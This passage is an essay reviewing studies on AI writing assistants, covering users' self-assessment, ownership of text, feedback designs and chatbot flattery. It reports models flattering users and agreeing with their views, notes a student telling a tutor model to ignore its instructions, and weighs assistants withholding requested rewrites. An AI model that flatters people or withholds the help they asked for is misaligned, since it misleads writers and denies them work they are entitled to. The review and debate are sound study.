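Among people who chose to see ChatGPT's plan, the more confident ones wrote slightly less complete plans. When the researchers assigned ChatGPT's plans at random, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and seeing an AI plan made no clear difference to that pattern. Copying probably explains the contrast. ChatGPT's plans were long and detailed, and less confident people copied more of them, which gave them the most complete plans. AI seemed to distort people's judgment of their own ability only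 in the experiment where they chose whether to use it.

Colombatto and colleagues also removed important steps from ChatGPT's plans without telling participants. In the randomized experiment, people who saw these plans included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. The group that saw ChatGPT's plans still wrote more complete plans overall (56% against 44%). A polished letter may likewise be better than one the writer would have written alone but lack a point she would have remembered.

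### Puzzles with and without hints

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested whether people's performance with AI predicts their later performance without it. They asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes when some could request hints from a simulated AI, and then alone again. Each hint gave the correct position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point. The researchers measured performance as the number of objects in the right place per minute.

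They then predicted each person's final performance from their performance in the middle period. For people who had requested hints, the prediction was on average 0.22 objects per minute too high, about 6% above their actual 3.42. For people who had not, it was 0.15 too low. Errors in this kind of prediction cancel out across the whole sample, so if the prediction is too high for one group it has to be too low for the other, and the informative number is the gap of 0.37 between them.

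The overestimate is the error people would make if they judged their unaided performance by their assisted performance, as the office manager would if she judged her own writing by her polished letters. Nobody in this experiment estimated their own ability.

The researchers randomly assigned the price of hints and who could get them, but participants decided whether to ask. Of the 82 people with access, 33 never did. Those who asked may have been slower to learn the puzzles anyway. The evidence was weaker when the researchers compared everyone by assigned group, whether or not they had asked for hints. Performance improved by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without hints, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap ones. The difference between cheap hints and none was significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10% level.

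An earlier experiment by the same research group did ask people about their progress. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 132 people hints that revealed half of the solution. Among the people who got these hints, the weaker half agreed more strongly than the stronger half that they had "found a strategy" (4.37 against 4.04), although they later solved the puzzles about half as fast. Without hints, the two halves gave almost the same answers (4.13 and 4.06). The researchers assigned the hints at random, but only 43 people got this kind of hint, about 20 in each half, so the difference could be chance. The slower solvers may also have been right that they had found a strategy, even if it worked slowly.

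*You Did Not Learn That With AI* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a similar result from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. Researchers randomly assigned 88 students to use GPT-4o while learning a concept, solving problems or reviewing answers. Among those who used it to solve problems, the heaviest users scored lower on a later test but reported learning more. The students decided how heavily to use it, so this comparison is not randomized either. Students who knew less at the start may have needed more help, and may really have learned more despite scoring lower.

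### Whether AI separates output from self-assessment

Koch combines findings like these into a single claim, called metacognitive decoupling (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). Before AI, a beginner's essay usually read like one, so both the reader and the writer could judge the writer's ability from it. Koch argues that AI improves what people produce much more than what they understand, and that because people judge themselves by what they produce, their estimates of their own ability become less accurate, or at least don't improve.

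There is good evidence that AI tools can improve people's output more than their understanding. In the cover-letter experiments, people kept only about a third of the advantage the tool gave them after they lost access to it. In the Chinese county, homework scores rose while exam scores fell.

It is much less clear that people judge themselves by their output. In Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment, ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 questions and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, but they were estimating their score with ChatGPT's help, so they were right to take that help into account. In the first experiment, people's estimates of what they could do alone did not change. In the two writing experiments that checked self-judgement, people who had used AI rated their writing skill or their knowledge no higher than people who had not. If people judged themselves by their output,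 writers' confidence in working alone should have risen in the experiment by Park and colleagues, because their essays contained a good deal of GPT-4.1's text, but on average it fell.

The writers' confidence started at about 6 out of 7. If most of them wrote less well than that, the fall after seeing GPT-4.1's version could have made their estimates more accurate. Nobody graded their unaided writing, so it is impossible to tell.

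The accuracy part of Koch's claim is hard to disprove because it allows for both estimates that get worse and estimates that stay as bad as before. The second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which bias and resolution were the same with and without ChatGPT, is consistent with the claim, but also with the view that AI has no effect on calibration. If Koch claimed only that AI makes people's estimates less accurate, that experiment would be evidence against the claim.

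Koch acknowledges that the evidence comes from a narrow set of tasks and calls for studies of writing, among other things. Koch also expects the separation to be smaller for people who have expertise or get feedback from others, as many professional writers do.

### Writing has no answer key

The law school questions had right answers, and participants in the puzzle experiments saw the solution after every puzzle. The office manager gets much less feedback. The supplier replies days later about the boxes, so she finds out whether she will get a refund but not whether her second paragraph was confusing. If her chatbot praises every draft, that won't correct her either. She could overrate her writing for years without anything to change her mind. The experiments above would not show this because they gave participants little time to build up a false impression.

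Weak feedback also makes misjudgement harder to measure. On a test of 20 questions, the estimate and the score are both a number of right answers. When the office manager rates her writing at 72 and a marker gives it 60, they may simply disagree about what 72 means. If markers are five points stricter than writers expect, everyone will look five points overconfident, whether they use a tool or not. Researchers can remove this problem by comparing two groups:

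effect of the tool on bias = bias of tool users − bias of the comparison group

Subtracting one group's figure from the other's cancels out any strictness that affects both groups equally. In the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the difference is 3.82 − 3.91 = −0.09.

Random disagreement between markers lowers resolution, because a writer can't know which of her letters will go to a generous marker. It leaves bias unchanged, because the generous and harsh marks average out. The lower resolution could make writers seem to know their own strengths less well than people taking a logic test, even if they know them equally well.

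Researchers could measure misjudgement by asking writers to predict something that can be counted. For a few months, half of a group would polish their letters with an AI tool and half would write alone. Everyone would then write a letter without the tool and predict how many of ten readers would prefer it to a standard one, and ten readers would choose. If the tool users overestimated the number by more than the others did, the tool would have inflated their opinion of their own writing.

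## How an assistant can correct text without replacing the writer

When a writer asks a chatbot to polish a text, it can return a finished version, mark its changes, comment on the draft or ask questions about it. Suppose the office manager writes this notice for the staff kitchen:

> Dishes is being left in the sink, which it is not nice for the cleaner who have to wash it. Please everybody wash their dishes the same day, otherwise they will be put away on Friday.

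By "put away" she means that she will move the dishes to a box in the storeroom. A chatbot could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | What she gets | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent rewrite | "People have been leaving dishes in the sink, and our cleaner has had to wash them. Please wash your own dishes the same day. We will throw away anything left there on Friday." | Compare it with her draft to find what changed |
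| Rewrite with changes marked and explained | The same text, with notes such as "'Who have' is now 'has', because there is one cleaner" and "'Put away' is now 'throw away', which seemed to be the meaning" | Accept or reject each change |
| Comments only | "'Dishes' is plural, but 'is' is singular." "'Put away' could mean in a cupboard or in the bin." | Find the right words herself |
| Questions only | "What will happen to the dishes on Friday?" "Who leaves them in the sink?" | Work out what is wrong, then fix it |

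The unmarked rewrite takes the writer the least time, but if she pins it up without reading it closely, her notice will threaten to throw away her colleagues' mugs. The marked version contains the same mistake, but the note about "put away" shows her which correction was a guess. Notes work less well on a long report, where she may be tempted to accept all 40 changes at once.

Comments leave the wording to the writer, so she has to know that "dishes" takes "are". A question is the best response to "put away", since only she knows what she plans to do on Friday. But questions won't teach her a verb form she has never learned. Comments and questions also don't show her a polished version, which the cover-letter experiments found people can learn from.

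### Comments beside the text

*AnchoredAI* compared two versions of an AI assistant by having 22 university students revise essays in Microsoft Word. One version answered in a chat panel, and the other attached short comments to particular passages. Each student had eight minutes for each of four essays. With each version, they revised one essay for grammar and wording and another for structure.

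When students used the chat panel to work on grammar and wording, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time and changed 22.5% of the essay. When they used comments, they pasted an average of 35 words at a time and changed 6.8%. Correcting grammar should rarely require changing a fifth of an essay, so the chat panel probably led to many unnecessary edits. When students worked on structure, the share of the essay they changed did not differ significantly between the chat panel and comments.

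With comments rather than the chat panel, the students agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision (an average rating of 4.0 against 2.3) and felt more in control (4.1 against 3.5). They also rated the work as more mentally demanding (81 out of 100 against 52). The researchers call this a "desirable difficulty", a psychology term for an obstacle that helps people learn.

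The experiment measured editing behaviour and feelings, so it can't show whether the difficulty helped anyone learn. The students were revising strangers' essays, so none of them saw their own sentences corrected. When editing grammar and wording, they used about seven and a half of their eight minutes with either version, so the time limit may have hidden how much longer comments would normally take.

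There is better evidence that comments improve the text itself. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants who commented on their essays. Some students had assistants who could adopt or edit comments suggested by an AI system, and they produced better revisions than students whose assistants worked without AI. The students could see the comments while they revised, so the trial measured assisted performance rather than skill. The assistants could also correct bad suggestions, which someone using a chatbot alone has to do herself.

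### Help modelled on writing centres

Early university writing centres in the United States, from around the 1940s, mostly corrected students' papers. From the 1980s, tutors increasingly tried to improve students' writing skills rather than their papers, by asking about their goals, reacting as a reader would and leaving the corrections to them.

Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, interviewed ten tutors and built an AI tool, Writor, based on the tutors' principles. Writor helps writers set goals, praises and criticises particular sentences, and discusses them with the writer, but it avoids producing text the writer could copy. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers then tried it. Of the 25 who answered a question about whether it gave them text to copy, 21 said it never did. In the chats of the other four, it did so in 5 of 94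 exchanges.

The experts rated Writor's balance of praise and criticism at 3.84 out of 5 but its overall helpfulness at 3.00. They tended to prefer it to other AI tools but rated it below human tutors. Some of the strongest support came from teachers who distrust AI in writing, which suggests that they were partly approving of the principle behind the tool. Most of the experts tried it on sample texts, and no students took part. The study shows that teachers recognise their own methods in the tool, but it did not measure students' skill or feelings.

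The writing centres themselves have a better record. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues cite research in which the centres improved students' self-efficacy and writing quality. But a student who books an hour with a tutor has already decided to work on her writing, unlike someone who wants to send an email quickly.

### Questions instead of corrections

In *Critical Inker*, Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) describe a tool they built to check the logic of a writer's essay. After she finishes a draft, a language model lists her claims and the reasons for them, then judges whether each reason supports its claim. One version highlights the flaws and explains them. The other asks Socratic questions, such as how a particular reason supports a particular claim. This version adds a reminder to the text only after she has described the problem in her own words.

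In a test on 100 short pairs of statements, the tool's model judged correctly 87% of the time whether one followed from the other. If it were as accurate on an essay with ten such steps, it would misjudge one or two of them on average. A mistaken question may then lead the writer to look for a flaw that isn't there, whereas she can reject a mistaken explanation once she has read it.

Seven people each wrote one essay with the tool and described the experience afterwards. Four received questions and three saw highlighted flaws. One said the questions "let me think for myself", while another complained about a question that the next sentence of the essay already answered. These comments can help the designers improve the tool, but the pilot did not test anyone's skill.

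Writers may also overlook questions. In the gratitude-writing experiment by Bui and colleagues, some participants missed the questions, which appeared in a side panel. Participants also rated the version that suggested the next words as easier to use.

*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these design studies that had people write something new without the tool. The researchers asked 79 medical and nursing students to write 150 words interpreting charts from a healthcare simulation. They randomly gave 39 students a reactive assistant, which answered only when asked, and 40 a proactive one, which led them through a series of questions and gave feedback. The students then wrote about new charts with no assistant, and two raters scored both texts.

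In conversation, students with the proactive assistant more often connected facts from the charts with general ideas, while those with the reactive one focused more on facts and procedure. But the type of assistant was not significantly linked to how well students wrote alone afterwards. Students who knew more about generative AI did slightly better, and those who had written well with the assistant tended to write well without it.

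With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on a simple difference between groups is roughly ±0.44 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a useful effect. No group wrote the first text without AI, and the students wrote the second text straight after the first, so the study can't show whether either assistant taught them anything. It found only that an assistant that asked questions had no detectable advantage over one that waited for the student to ask.

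### Limits on how much the tool writes

Another approach lets the tool supply text but limits how much, or changes how it sounds. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a model presented as a style and tone coach. Suggestions appeared only when the writer asked, and were never longer than a sentence.

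Even so, on a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Everyone wrote the email alone and the other two with AI, so part of the difference could come from the type of text. People may feel more attached to an email than to a proposal for a fictional company.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers randomly chose half of the participants to supply a sample of their own writing, which the tool used to imitate their style. These participants' sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than that of the others, which recovered a little under half of the loss. The share of their text that came from the AI was also about five percentage points higher. A tool that imitates a writer well can apparently make her feel that the text is more her own while she writes less of it. Zhang and colleagues measured feelings,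 effort and the quality of the texts, but not how well people could later write alone.

In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 24 students into three groups of eight to write a short essay. One group had no AI, one had unlimited access to AI, and one could send at most three prompts to a chatbot that gave only general guidance in 100 words or less. Essay grades were almost the same, between 88% and 90% in every group.

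Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. But even if the limit had no effect, a difference of at least three students would occur by chance nearly one time in three. The chatbots also differed in what they would write, so the limit on prompts may not explain the result. The students with limited access used more of their prompts on major revisions than on small ones, which makes sense because they had only three. Christenson and colleagues did not test later writing without AI, so the study provides evidence about ownership and behaviour but not about skill.

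### Praise

If Bandura is right about encouragement, a chatbot's praise should raise a writer's self-efficacy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that AI praise does this in the short term, but that repeated and excessive praise makes people overconfident and less aware of their mistakes. The paper predicts these effects without testing them in an experiment.

The closest experimental evidence comes from conversations about politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily, made people rate themselves more highly compared with others. Praise for a paragraph might not change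 people's view of their writing in the same way.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested flattering feedback on people's own writing. They had 198 people write two emails without AI, including a complaint about a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. Participants then revised the emails after feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers told one version to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no instructions about its manner. None was supposed to rewrite the email.

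Another model scored the emails from 0 to 5. Revision raised the scores by an average of 0.30 points, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. The margin of error was about 0.15 points either way, half the average improvement, so a modest effect of flattery remains possible. Flattery may have done little damage because a chatbot can call an email excellent and still point out that it lacks an order number. These results don't show whether praise changed people's opinion of their own writing.

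Naveed and Fain also checked how the versions responded to other work, such as poems and arguments. When the user said they had written the text, the version without special instructions gave more positive feedback in about 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. Even the version that put accuracy first did so in 64%. A writer who wants a frank opinion might do better not to mention that she wrote the text.

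People seem to like flattery without noticing it. In a separate study by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same versions and rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. In two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 1,604 participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They also thought the flattering and non-flattering models were equally objective, according to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, so a writer may not know to discount a chatbot's praise.

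Flattery may do less harm when the advice is otherwise good. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that an ordinary model flattered people, but that talking to it made them more accurate, on average, on questions with a right answer. It also made them more confident in their choices, and they had some reason to be, since they were right more often. A kitchen notice has no right answer, so it's harder to say how much confidence the office manager should gain from praise for it.

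Praise is probably also more useful when it is specific. Several of the experts who tried Writor valued praise, and one liked that it pointed out what was good about a sentence. If the chatbot writes "Great notice!", the office manager learns only that it approves. It could instead tell her that naming Friday makes the deadline clear, which she can use again.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out flattery and tells Claude not to try to make people use it or rely on it more. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that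 relying on it is not in her interest.

By this standard, Claude should polish the kitchen notice if the office manager only wants a clear notice. If she has mentioned that she is trying to improve her English, Claude should explain the corrections or leave some for her to make.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers ChatGPT, has included a section against sycophancy since 2025. When a user asks for criticism of her work, the model should give constructive feedback and act as a firm sounding board rather than hand out praise. In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage on dependence, but it concerns emotional reliance and isolation rather than the loss of a skill. For learners, the Model Spec leaves much to whoever sets up the product. If a developer has made the model a tutor that gives hints, a student should not be able to get the whole solution by telling it to ignore those instructions. ChatGPT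 users can also turn on study mode, introduced in July 2025, which guides them with questions and hints.

These documents describe what the companies intend, but the models don't always behave that way. On Naveed and Fain's question sets, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral.

### Teaching people who did not ask

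Many people who ask a chatbot to polish a text probably never say whether they want to learn from it. Those who think the assistant should protect their skill anyway argue that the writer can't easily do so herself, because she sees good letters going out and little sign that she is losing practice. If she would be unhappy to find in five years that she can't write a letter alone, then giving her only what she asks for today ignores something she cares about. Three of the experts who tried Writor wrote that AI for writing needs to move towards tools that don't write the text.

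However, some people want corrections without lessons. The office manager wants a notice that her colleagues will understand, and she has other work to do. Adults often give up skills, and few people expect tax software to teach them accounting. Attaching a lesson to every correction takes away the office manager's choice about which skills are worth her time. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving suggestions only on request because unrequested help can interrupt writers and make them feel managed. They did not test this, since their own editor always waited for a request. A writer who finds the lessons annoying can also switch to a tool that rewrites her text without comment.

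The evidence for withholding the polished text is also weak. *AnchoredAI* and the studies of Writor and Critical Inker did not test later writing, and Jin and colleagues found no link between the type of assistant and what students wrote alone. An assistant that withholds a rewrite to protect a writer's skill may deprive her of an example she could learn from.

Polishing helps some writers do things they would otherwise struggle to do. In *LaMPost*, Goodman, Buehler and colleagues (2022) asked 19 adults with dyslexia to try an email editor that could summarise, suggest changes and rewrite passages. It ran on LaMDA, a Google model that is now far out of date. Rewriting got the highest usefulness rating of the three main features, and nine participants chose it as the most useful. Fifteen of the 19 already felt confident that they could write emails, but participants had trouble getting thoughts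 into words, finding the right tone and proofreading. One recalled a recipient who phoned that evening because he had no idea what the email was asking.

Practice may not remove these difficulties, because many effects of dyslexia last into adulthood. A comment telling a dyslexic writer to check her spelling leaves her with the task she needed help with. One participant had to look up how to spell "formal" on a phone before asking the editor to make a text more formal.

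A similar argument applies to people who write in a second language. A nurse applying for a job in her third language competes with native speakers, and an employer may read her grammar mistakes as carelessness. Polishing her letter lets the employer judge her experience. Before chatbots, she might have asked a friend or paid an editor to correct it, and few people would have told her to practise instead. But many second-language writers also want to improve, and a student in a language class is there to practise. Polishing may also make the nurse's letter sound less like her, since Liu, Gallagher and colleagues cite research in which AI suggestions pushed people's writing towards dominant cultural norms.

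Access is a good reason to give these writers clean text, but not to hide what changed. In the LaMPost study, 13 of the 19 participants complained about inaccurate or irrelevant results, and one rewrite mentioned a patio that wasn't in the original email. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but someone who finds rereading difficult, or who doesn't know the second meaning of a phrase, is less likely to catch the ones that remain. A one-line note that "put away" has become "throw away" would help the office manager whether or not she wants to improve her English.
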